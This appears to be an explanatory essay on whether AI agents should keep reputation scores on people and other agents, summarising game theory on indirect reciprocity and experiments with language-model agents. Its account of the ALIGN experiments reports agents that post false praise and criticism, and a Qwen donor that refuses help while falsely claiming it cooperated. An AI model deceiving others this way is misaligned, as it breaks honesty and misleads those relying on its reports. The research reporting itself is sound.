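# Should AI agents keep reputation scores on the humans and agents they deal with?

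## What is a reputation score, and why would an AI agent keep one?

A reputation score is a number or grade that summarises a party's past conduct in a form others can act on. On an auction site, for example, buyers use the stars beside a seller's name to decide whether to pay someone they have never met. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying things, to pursue a goal for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents now deal with strangers on their principals' behalf and can record what happened. Whether they should turn those records into scores depends a good deal on whom the scores describe and who else can see them.

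Agents can already handle such dealings from start to finish. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the AI company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of its employees. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human sign-off. Cheating would have been awkward because the traders were colleagues who met afterwards to hand over the goods, a protection most markets lack. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already compare prices, negotiate and buy for people, while it remains unsettled "who or what is really on the other end". In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues expect agents to transact at scales and speeds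 that humans cannot directly oversee.

### From a fact to a number

Suppose a shopping agent buys a used bicycle from a private seller, and the bicycle arrives late and damaged. Four things might follow:

1. The agent remembers the delivery.
2. It trusts that seller less with the next delivery, and asks for tracked shipping or pays only on arrival.
3. It sends a rating of the seller to other agents.
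4. A landlord's agent finds the rating and, on the strength of it, refuses the seller a flat.

All four of these are based on the same late bicycle, but the last is much easier to object to than the first.

The agent starts with a remembered fact: the bicycle was due on Tuesday and came on Friday with a bent wheel. Anyone with the delivery slip and a photograph can check it. (When an AI assistant stores information about its own user and draws on it in later conversations, this is usually called assistant memory.) Even the agent's record of the delivery is incomplete, because the agent doesn't know who bent the wheel.

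A trust estimate is an agent's own expectation of how a particular party will behave in a particular kind of dealing. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) adopts Gambetta's definition of trust as the subjective probability that another party will do something on which one's own welfare depends. If a seller's wheel arrived bent last Friday, the agent can use that fact to predict how an order next month will go. The prediction can be wrong even though the fact is certain, since the seller may well pack the next parcel properly. The estimate also applies only to the kind of dealing it was made for. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to mind her child and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, but it does not follow that Alice should leave the child with Eric.

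The decision to rely on someone depends on the stakes as well as on an estimate of their reliability. Jøsang points out that a person may refuse to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but use it in a real fire, though the rope is no stronger. Similarly, a shopping agent could buy a $5 pump from a doubtful seller but avoid the same seller for a $500 bicycle.

A party's reputation is what a group believes about it based on its past conduct, and it is available to those who have never dealt with that party. Much of it spreads through gossip, meaning messages that judge an absent third party. Jøsang illustrates the difference between reputation and trust with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker has private knowledge that outweighs the group's view. Strangers have no such knowledge, so they gain the most from reputations, but they are also the least able to find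 out what a reputation is based on.

A reputation score is a trust estimate or a reputation reduced to a number or grade that someone can use to make a decision. In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes marking every student paper with both paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. The comments can respond to what the student was trying to do, but a law school's admissions office can do almost nothing with them. The grade can be used anywhere and averaged with other grades. Data, in Nguyen's phrase, gains "portability and aggregability at the price of context-sensitivity and nuance". Similarly, a two-star rating for a late bicycle is easy to share and average but leaves out the circumstances.

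Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system for groups of language-model agents in which every record holds a number from −1 to 1 and a judgement in words. Each record also holds the setting and the role in which the party acted, because someone may be "a good parent but not a good colleague". A recipient can still look only at the number and ignore the rest of the record.

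A profile uses records of this kind, and often unrelated ones, to assess or predict something about a person. The legal term for this is profiling. *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, quotes a definition that covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate a natural person's "reliability" and "behaviour", among other things. The resulting profile is itself new personal data. In one of the regulator's examples, an algorithm scans social media posts for words suggesting "safe" or "unsafe" driving and sets the insurance premium accordingly. The advantage of a profile is that it can cover things nobody has observed. The landlord's agent uses it this way when it treats a bent wheel as evidence about unpaid rent. That step moves towards social scoring, which means rating people over time on their conduct or character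 in a way that leads to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment. The EU bans some forms of social scoring.

### Why a record can change behaviour

Packing a bicycle properly takes the seller an hour and some cardboard, and it protects the wheels during shipping. A seller who has already been paid and will never deal with this buyer again gains nothing from the effort. If every seller skips it, people who both buy and sell end up worse off. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if everyone cooperates.

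Regular trading partners can rely on direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me. Indirect reciprocity covers people who may never meet twice. I help you because you helped others, so I need to know what you did when I was not there. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by evidence, with direct reciprocity using a player's own experience and indirect reciprocity also using the experience of others.

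Researchers isolate indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two players are matched at random, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The pair never meets again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents play a version in which each donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a new partner.

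*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which Swiss students played a donation game for money. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4. A student who gives once and receives once ends up 2 francs ahead. One who receives but refuses to give ends up 4 francs ahead, but if everybody refuses, nobody gets anything. The students played under pseudonyms, and before choosing, each donor could see how the receiver had acted as a donor in earlier rounds. The simplest way to sum up such a history is an image score, which rises by a point each time someone helps and falls by a point each time they refuse. Such a record can make giving profitable if later partners are likely enough to know of it and the benefit is large enough compared with the cost.

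### The simplest formula

An image score of +6 can mean six good deeds out of six or 53 out of 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a measure for online trade that estimates a probability instead:

beta estimate = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad dealings so far. Before any dealings, every probability of good conduct from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.50. Each good dealing then shifts weight towards the higher probabilities and each bad one towards the lower, by the ordinary rules of statistics, and the formula gives the new average. The result is the same as if everyone started with one good dealing and one bad one, so a single success doesn't produce a perfect score. The formula is still in use, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*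 (2026) gives it in the same form.

| Good dealings | Bad dealings | Beta estimate | Range holding 95% of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.84 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A newcomer starts at 0.50. The bicycle seller, with one bad delivery and no other history, drops to 0.33. The two sellers at the bottom of the table have similar scores, but one has ten times as many dealings as the other. Two more bad deliveries would lower the score of the seller with ten dealings from 0.75 to 0.64, and that of the seller with a hundred from 0.79 to 0.78. An agent that receives only the score cannot tell whether it is based on ten dealings or a hundred.

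Jøsang and Ismail also let a dealing count as partly good. Suppose the seller apologises and refunds some of the price, and the agent records the delivery as half good and half bad. Oddly, the score is then (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 0.50, the same as a stranger's. An agent can combine several agents' ratings by adding up the good counts and the bad counts, but Jøsang and Ismail require the ratings to be independent, so that no report counts twice. If ten agents repeat the story of the bicycle and a careless recipient records ten bad deliveries, the seller's score falls to 0.08.

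A score also leaves out what kind of dealings it is based on. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. Jøsang and Ismail's partial solution is to give more weight to ratings from expensive transactions. That would help with paintings but not with the landlord's agent's problem, because even a hundred bicycle sales, however well weighted, are evidence only about how someone sells bicycles.

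A score that only counts bad dealings doesn't record the reasons for them. A seller who lied about the goods and a seller whose courier dropped the box each get one bad dealing on their record. Image scores have the same defect. Schmid and colleagues explain that a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as the cheat did, so players have no incentive to punish cheats.

Designers of records for agents know that context matters, but they do not always require it. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where agents can find one another and post feedback. The registries run on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a client agent could give the agent that had served it a rating such as 95, but did not have to record the task, the skill involved or proof of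 payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the registries that followed, draws on older trust research to argue that reputation is meaningful only when the feedback has context and the reviewer is credible.

### Who is scored, and who sees the record

It matters whether the party being scored is a human or an agent. A bad score from selling a bicycle can hurt a person elsewhere, such as when they try to rent a flat. A software agent doesn't need somewhere to live, and its operator can repair or replace it. The distinction is less clear when an agent acts for one person. Each agent in Anthropic's market represented a single employee, so a bad score for the agent would have reflected directly on that employee.

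Whether the record is private or shared matters just as much. In the bicycle case, the seller can lose one customer through the agent's private memory and lowered trust, but many through the shared rating. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* makes a similar distinction between the individual memories behind direct reciprocity and the collective memories behind indirect reciprocity. Even when a reputation is shared, Jøsang and Ismail insist that it is always someone's view of a party and that no objective version exists, which is easy to forget when the view appears as a number in a public registry.

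An AI agent might keep reputation scores because legal action can be impractical when a trade goes wrong. A lawsuit over a used bicycle would cost more than the bicycle, and when buyer and seller live in different countries, it may be unclear whose law applies. Jøsang and Ismail designed their system with such trades in mind. An agent that forgot every dealing could repeatedly send its principal's money to the same careless seller. A record also helps careful sellers who aren't well known, and it gives any seller who expects a rating a reason to pack well. The ICO accepts that profiling can lead to quicker and more consistent decisions, which matters more when agents trade faster than a human could supervise.

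One objection to reputation scores is that the person being scored often does not know that a record exists. The ICO lists this among the risks of profiling, along with uses that people did not expect and a margin of error that never goes away. An honest seller whose courier drops parcels can be wrongly marked as untrustworthy, a false positive, and may never learn why a landlord later turned them down. Dishonest parties can abandon an identity with a bad record and start again under a new one, which is called whitewashing. They can also create many identities to praise themselves or attack others, which is called a Sybil attack. Bad records therefore do the most harm to people who keep their own names, and some of those records are permanent by design. Under the first draft of ERC-8004, nobody can delete the pointers to feedback on the blockchain, which De Rossi and colleagues list as a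 security feature.

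## When does keeping track of reputation make cooperation pay?

A good reputation is worth keeping if an agent gains more from it than it gives up to maintain it. In the donation game, a donor gives up *c* each time it helps. The return is harder to see because it comes later and from someone else. Game theorists have worked out how large that return must be, and who must hear about the donor's conduct before the donor receives it.

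### What a clean record earns

In the version of the game that Zhu and colleagues analyse, donors and recipients swap roles every round. Suppose that a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5. Suppose also that everyone helps until someone refuses, after which nobody helps again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

A donor who helps pays 1 now, receives 5 in the next round, pays 1 in the round after that, and so on. Later payoffs count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number no greater than 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. One can also read it as the chance that there will be a next round. The whole stream adds up to

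−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

Each pair of rounds contributes γb − c, and each pair counts γ² as much as the pair before it, which is where the denominator comes from. A donor who refuses saves the 1 but never receives anything again, so refusing is worth 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γb − c is not negative, that is, when

γ ≥ c/b

With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold for γ is 0.2. This is lenient, since a party needs to care about the next round only a fifth as much as about the present one. By helping, the donor gains 18.4 points at γ = 0.9 and 2 points at γ = 0.5, but loses about half a point at γ = 0.1. If b were only 1.25, γ would have to be at least 0.8.

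### Who has to know

Zhu and colleagues prove four results about when agents can rely on this arithmetic. They look for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no agent could gain, at any point in the game, by being the only one to change strategy.

If everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to cooperate in every round, even when every act is public. A seller who will close shop for good on Friday has no reason to pack Friday's bicycle well. If Friday's buyers will get a bad bicycle however the seller packs on Thursday, the seller gains nothing by packing well on Thursday either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

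Everyone refusing to help is also the only equilibrium in an endless game if only the donor and the recipient learn what the donor did. The proof assumes the two never meet again, so it doesn't cover regular partners, who can return favors directly. An AI agent's private memory can therefore protect it in repeat dealings, but it gives a stranger who will never come back no reason to cooperate.

In an endless game, cooperation is possible when everyone sees every act and γ is at least c/b. Under the same condition on γ, it is also possible when only the recipient sees the act and then broadcasts a report of it. Recipients tell the truth in this second equilibrium, but only because they have nothing to gain by lying. Their future income doesn't depend on what they report, so any small bribe or grudge would be enough to make them lie.

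Refusing to help anyone remains an equilibrium even with public reports. If everyone else refuses regardless of the record, a donor who helps loses 1 and gets nothing back. The theory establishes that records can support cooperation, but not whether a group will cooperate.

### Image scoring and its flaw

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), which started this line of work, models a strategy more forgiving than a grim trigger. Players start with an image score of 0 and help only those whose score reaches their own minimum. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit that minimum. In one simulated population of 100, everyone had a minimum of 0 after 166 generations, so they helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

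The result did not last once Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally adopt a different minimum. In a group where everybody cooperates, players who help anyone do as well as those who check scores, so they can spread by chance. Once there are enough of these players, cheats can exploit them and take over. Strict scorers then drive out the cheats, and the cycle starts again.

In a simplified version of Nowak and Sigmund's model, with only good and bad scores, cooperation can be stable only if the probability *q* of knowing another player's score exceeds c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5, a donor must know the score of more than one recipient in five. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 1.5 if everyone knows every score but 9 if *q* is 0.25. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made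 up 90% of a group of 20 over the long run, 47% of a group of 50 and 18% of a group of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge a flaw in image scoring, which is that a player who refuses to help a cheat loses a point. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found cooperation under image scoring breaks down when players sometimes fail to give the help they intended. An honest player who fails to help by accident loses a point, and players who then punish that player by refusing help lose points too.

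The strategy behind Zhu and colleagues' gossip result has the same weakness. Recipients report only whether the donor helped, so a donor who refuses to help a reported cheat is also recorded as a defector. With γ = 0.9 and everyone else's record clean, that donor gets 0 by following the strategy but would get 18.4 by helping the cheat and then carrying on as before. This situation arises only if someone cheats, but a rule for dealing with cheats should work in that case.

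The flaw matters less where parties can choose whom to deal with. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let donors give to anyone in their group instead of assigning them a recipient. Image scoring then produced almost maximal cooperation instead of the cycles. A shopping agent usually has this kind of choice, because it can buy from another seller without publicly refusing anyone.

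### Rules that look at the recipient

The usual fix is to judge a refusal to help by the reputation of whoever was refused. The table shows how observers judge a donor under four well-known rules, as set out in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024).

| Rule | Helps a good party | Refuses a good party | Helps a bad party | Refuses a bad party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
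| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

When everyone agrees on who is good, a rule has to pass two tests. The amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good standing, multiplied by *b*, must be more than *c* when the recipient is good and less than *c* when the recipient is bad. Image scoring gives 5 in both cases, so donors do best by helping bad recipients too. Simple standing gives 5 for a good recipient and 0 for a bad one, and stern judging gives 5 and −5. Shunning also passes both tests, but it fails because any donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, whether or not they help, so bad standing spreads.

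Two theorists, Ohtsuki and Iwasa, searched in the 2000s through all the rules of this kind, including those that also take the donor's own earlier standing into account. Eight of them kept cooperation going and held off cheats, and the field has called them the "leading eight" ever since. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight have in common:

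- Good parties help each other and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good party becomes bad.
- A good party can refuse a bad one and stay good.
- A bad party becomes good again by helping a good one.

The eight differ only in how they treat dealings with bad recipients. Three cases can leave the donor with either a good or a bad reputation: a good donor helps a bad recipient, a bad donor helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor refuses to help one. These three either-or choices give eight combinations, which include simple standing and stern judging.

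Glynatsi and colleagues extended the theory to any rate of error by calculating the long-run value of a good standing. Under simple standing and stern judging, their formula gives exactly *b*, the benefit of being helped once. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each game, so on average it is the recipient once before it is next the donor, when its act replaces the old verdict. If observers record the wrong verdict 2% of the time, helping a good party raises the chance of a good standing by 96 percentage points. When *b* is 5, that increase is worth 4.8, while helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1.

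Software that learns by trial and error can find these equilibria too. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) had 500 learning agents play a similar game where a central system assigned reputations. The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but ended up refusing to help each other under image scoring and shunning. Even under the two successful rules, cooperation spread only after enough agents had begun to treat good and bad partners differently, as one would expect if universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

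The learning method also matters, because an agent has to connect its payoff today with something it did to a third party long before. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) placed a single learner among agents who already followed one of these rules. With several standard methods, the learner ended up treating everyone the same. With a method that modelled how each act would change the others' opinions, it reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation.

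### When observers disagree

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. Suppose that a group follows stern judging and everyone thinks well of Ann except Cleo, who mistook Ann's last act of help for a refusal. If Ben then helps Ann, the others mark him as good, but Cleo marks him as bad for helping someone she thinks is bad. When Cleo later refuses to help Ann, the others mark Cleo as bad because they think Ann is good. Cleo's one mistake has ruined her own reputation and given her a bad opinion of two honest people, even though everyone applied the same rule in good faith.

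In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight under private and incomplete information and found that these rules no longer supported cooperation well. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how the damage builds up in a group made up equally of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers, where observers misread 5% of acts. The rule-followers came to judge each other bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate, because early disagreements led to later ones. They also judged 7.5% of the unconditional refusers good.

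Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule of this kind is stable if opinions are statistically independent. A donor then can't infer from its own view of a recipient what an onlooker thinks of that recipient, so it can't predict how the onlooker will judge it for helping or refusing. It does best to help everyone or to help no one, depending on how much it gives up by helping.

How much observers agree depends on the rule. Murase and Hilbe considered groups in which everybody watches every act but judges it separately, with 2% errors. Under stern judging, if one observer considers someone good, there is only a 50% chance that another does too, and the rule is unstable at any ratio of benefit to cost. Under simple standing the chance is about 98%, but the rule is still stable only if *b* is less than about twice *c*. Any given observer considers roughly half of the people a donor thinks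 bad to be good, so helping them anyway brings in about *b*/2, which is more than *c* in the example where *b* is 5 and *c* is 1. A high ratio of benefit to cost makes cooperation easier when records are public, but here it gives donors a reason to help even people they consider bad.

### The remedies and what they cost

One way to end disagreement about who is good is to let a public body decide. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, modelled a small panel that broadcasts one verdict on each person, with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors. For each of the four rules in the table, some panel produced far more cooperation than private judgement did, and two members were usually enough. Stern judging and simple standing worked best with a strict panel, which calls people good only if all its members agree, while image scoring and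 shunning needed a lenient one.

The panel has to know how everyone behaves, and everyone adopts its mistakes. These mistakes hardly affect cooperation, because agreement keeps the rule stable. But they matter a great deal to a person wrongly marked as bad, since nobody is left who thinks otherwise. A panel also costs money to run, and some people will use its verdicts without paying. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) solve this in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* by assigning a bad image in advance to anyone who doesn't pay. This works in their model, but it makes a person who wants no part in the system look the same as a cheat.

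A group can also reach agreement through gossip, without a panel. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), players repeatedly copy one another's opinions of third parties, and with enough copying the group ends up with a single opinion of each person. According to Murase and Hilbe's version of the formula, with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, stern judging becomes stable once gossip has removed about 11% of the disagreement. But only 56% of donors help at that point, and getting close to full cooperation takes much more gossip.

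Copying opinions spreads mistaken ones as readily as correct ones, and it lets people learn about the conduct of someone they have never dealt with. Whether it promotes cooperation also depends on motives, as *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* found.

A third approach leaves judgement private and makes it more tolerant of error. Forgiving people at random is a bad way to do this. In the simulation with 5% errors, rule-followers who also overlooked 5% of bad conduct thought each other bad 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than before, because those who forgave a cheat and those who did not came to think badly of each other. They also thought constant refusers good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%.

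Finer scores make cooperation more robust to observers' mistakes. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had each player score every other from −5 to 5 and treat anyone at 0 or above as good, so one misreading rarely changed that judgment. Four of the leading eight strategies kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread a tenth of all acts. This remedy requires the least sharing of those discussed here, since nobody needs to publish anything. But each agent has to keep a longer history of everyone it observes, and an observer will treat a party with a score of 5 as bad only after it has cheated six times against players the observer considers good.

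Observers could also judge donors by what the donors themselves believed. Cleo would then forgive Ben, who had good reason to think well of Ann. Radzvilavicius and colleagues count this kind of empathy as an effective but demanding remedy, because someone has to find out what the donor believed. A donor who never wanted to help could claim to think badly of everybody.

### What the models take for granted

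Chiva Gil lists perfect observation, central scoring and identical agents as assumptions that still have to be dropped before such systems could be of practical use. Less obviously, the game also assumes that every act is either help or refusal, and that observers make mistakes at random. The late bicycle fits neither category, because nobody knows whether the seller or the courier bent the wheel. Human errors aren't random. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* describes people as working from a "muddle of imperfect, biased inputs". Biased errors could lower the same honest people's scores repeatedly, and neither gossip nor a panel would correct that if everyone shared the bias.

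The models also assume that every party gives up the same known amount by helping and gains the same known amount from being helped. A person who would have to give up far more than others, or who has nothing left to give, therefore looks the same as a cheat in such a record. They also assume that parties keep their names, but people and software can both open new accounts. The leading eight treat some punishment as justified, but Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people do the same.

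Software agents fit some of these assumptions better. A payment log can show whether an agent paid, and the agent's operator can often estimate the cost of a failed delivery.

The assumption about the penalty fails worst for humans. Under simple standing or stern judging, a player with a bad mark loses one donation on average, inside the same game, and the next good act towards a good party removes the mark. When the landlord's agent turns down a bicycle seller, the seller loses much more and can't undo the loss by packing the next bicycle well. The grim trigger's penalty is also permanent, and its equilibrium depends on nobody ever misreporting an act. If 2% of helpful acts were misreported as refusals, and the group permanently shut out anyone reported for refusing, a donor who always helped would last 50 donations on average before losing everyone's help.

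## Do reputation systems make language-model agents cooperate in experiments?

Reputation records have made language-model agents cooperate more in most experiments so far. The effect ranged from almost nothing in one game to a jump from no cooperation to full cooperation in another. The experiments described here scored only software agents playing for points, not people. An agent that the others shut out lost some points, but the loss had no effect after the game ended.

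### The first systems

In an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over successive generations. The best earners of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more by cooperating than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

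Zhu and colleagues object that this game had a fixed number of rounds. Their proof implies that, in such a game, the generosity of the Claude groups must have come from something other than a correct calculation of self-interest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out another limit, that each model played only with copies of itself.

Ren and colleagues built a fuller system called RepuNet, which keeps each record both in words and as a number. After each encounter, an agent rewrites its record of the partner based on the old record and what just happened, then decides whether to keep the partner for future dealings. It also keeps a record of how it thinks others see it. If the encounter left it pleased or displeased, it can gossip to another agent, which then revises its own record of the partner. RepuNet prompts the language model for each of these steps instead of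 using a formula.

Ren and colleagues tried RepuNet in three settings:

- The prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, and each earns more by refusing whatever the other does.
- A scheme for sharing a common resource, adapted from field experiments with people, in which taking part is voluntary.
- An investment game, in which one agent entrusts money to another and hopes to get a share of the proceeds.

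Cooperation lasted in all three settings when agents used RepuNet, but without it they exploited one another until cooperation collapsed. Under RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut ties with exploiters. When Ren and colleagues removed any single component of the system, cooperation fell, and in some cases it collapsed completely.

The cooperation can't be credited to the scores alone. RepuNet agents could also drop a bad partner, and Roberts's model suggests that choosing partners can make even a crude score work. Zhu and colleagues add that some RepuNet agents were altruistic from the start, which leaves open whether purely self-interested agents would have started cooperating.

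RepuNet agents preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas people, according to Ren and colleagues, lean towards bad news. This preference probably made the system milder than it could have been, because Ren and colleagues let an agent drop a partner after hearing criticism but not take on a stranger after hearing praise.

### Gossip among copies of one model

Zhu and colleagues set out to test a group of agents with no altruists. In their system, ALIGN, nine agents running on the same model played the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff, but did not tell them to cooperate.

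The agents also read that the game would go on indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 rounds, when each agent had been the donor four times. Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often donors helped when they had the chance, first with no gossip and then with four kinds of public report.

| Model | No gossip | Messages in words | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Messages plus donors' own reports |
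|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
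| Average | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip. With messages in words, all eight helped at least 60% of the time. The weaker models' results varied widely between runs. Qwen's average of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.24, so some of its runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. This is roughly what one would expect, because universal refusal is also an equilibrium of the game.

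Several models also responded to the incentives much as theory predicts. When the agents knew which round would be the last, five of the eight models never helped, even with gossip, and o4-mini helped 2% of the time. In this game, the theoretical threshold for cooperation is a discount factor of 0.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped when Zhu and colleagues set the factor at 0.1, but it helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.99.

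GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, helped 96% of the time in the game with a known last round, where helping could not benefit it, and always helped when the next round was worth only a tenth of the current one. Without gossip it helped only 36% of the time, so gossip clearly affected it, but it seems to have reacted to the presence of gossip rather than to the benefit of a good reputation. A group of such agents would look very cooperative in a test but be easy to exploit.

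Zhu and colleagues' prompts contained hints about how to find an equilibrium, but removing them only lowered average cooperation in the donation game from 0.86 to 0.83. Without the step in which agents reflected on past rounds, Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether, while the other six models helped at least 97% of the time.

### A market with reviews

The ALIGN experiment closest to a shopping agent's work had six sellers and six buyers. A seller could make a good product at a cost of 1 or a poor one at no cost. A buyer could order a standard product for 1, order a customised one for 3, or buy nothing. Buyers then posted reviews that everyone could read.

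With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of good products from 11% to 99%. Buyers responded by ordering the customised version 95% of the time, up from 8%, and both sides earned more. Reviews barely changed how GPT-4o Mini's sellers behaved, and they made good products only 13% of the time even with reviews. With o4-mini, the share was 82% without reviews and 83% with them.

The Kimi market shows that a reputation system can improve conduct without rewarding it. With reviews, its sellers also reached 99% good products, but buyers ordered the customised version only 38% of the time because they didn't trust the sellers enough to pay for it. A seller who makes a good product and sells it at the standard price only breaks even. The sellers' average reward per round fell from 1.05 to 0.76 once reviews began, while the buyers' doubled from 1.17 to 2.33.

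### Cheats and liars

Zhu and colleagues also put cheats among the agents. In one test, a single agent never helped and never posted a message. The others helped it less as they dealt with it more often and as reports about it spread. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and posted false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because they could compare what they read with their own experience. With a few models, this did not protect them enough.

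Cooperation suffered more when the donor could post its own claim about its conduct, true or false, alongside the recipient's message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promoted cooperation for most models, which is fair for five of the eight. But cooperation fell from 0.94 to 0.15 with Llama, from 0.73 to 0.22 with Kimi and from 0.69 to zero with Qwen. In one Qwen run, a donor refused to help and claimed to have cooperated. It wrote that the recipient would contradict it, but that later agents might not know whom to believe. The lie was shortsighted, since a group where nobody helps earns nothing, but one false claim beside each true one was enough to reduce cooperation.

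The recipients' messages were sometimes false too, even without planted liars. In one example from Qwen, Jack helped Kate, but her public message condemned him for defecting (refusing to cooperate) and advised others not to help him. Kate had nothing to gain by this. A recipient running on Gemini made the opposite mistake and thanked a donor who had refused to help. Average cooperation was high despite such errors, but the average doesn't show how they affected individual agents like Jack.

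### Do the words matter?

To test whether a simple score would be enough, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When nobody had told the agents what the digits meant, average cooperation fell from 0.86 to 0.43. One o4-mini donor that refused to help explained that signals without an interpretation could not enforce reciprocity. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, average cooperation was 0.77.

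Zhu and colleagues go a little beyond their evidence when they conclude that digits cannot fully replace messages in words. Four models did worse with digits, even when the digits had an agreed meaning. The largest drop was Qwen's, from 0.69 to 0.36, but with only five runs in each condition, its uncertainty is nearly as large as the drop itself. The other three drops are no more certain. The effect of agreeing on a meaning is much clearer, particularly for o4-mini, which went from 0.20 to 0.99.

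A number may be enough to sustain cooperation in a game where agents can only help or refuse, because a single digit can record everything that happened. These tests cannot show how much a score would leave out, compared with a few sentences, when a dealing is as unclear as the late bicycle.

### Records in a mixed group

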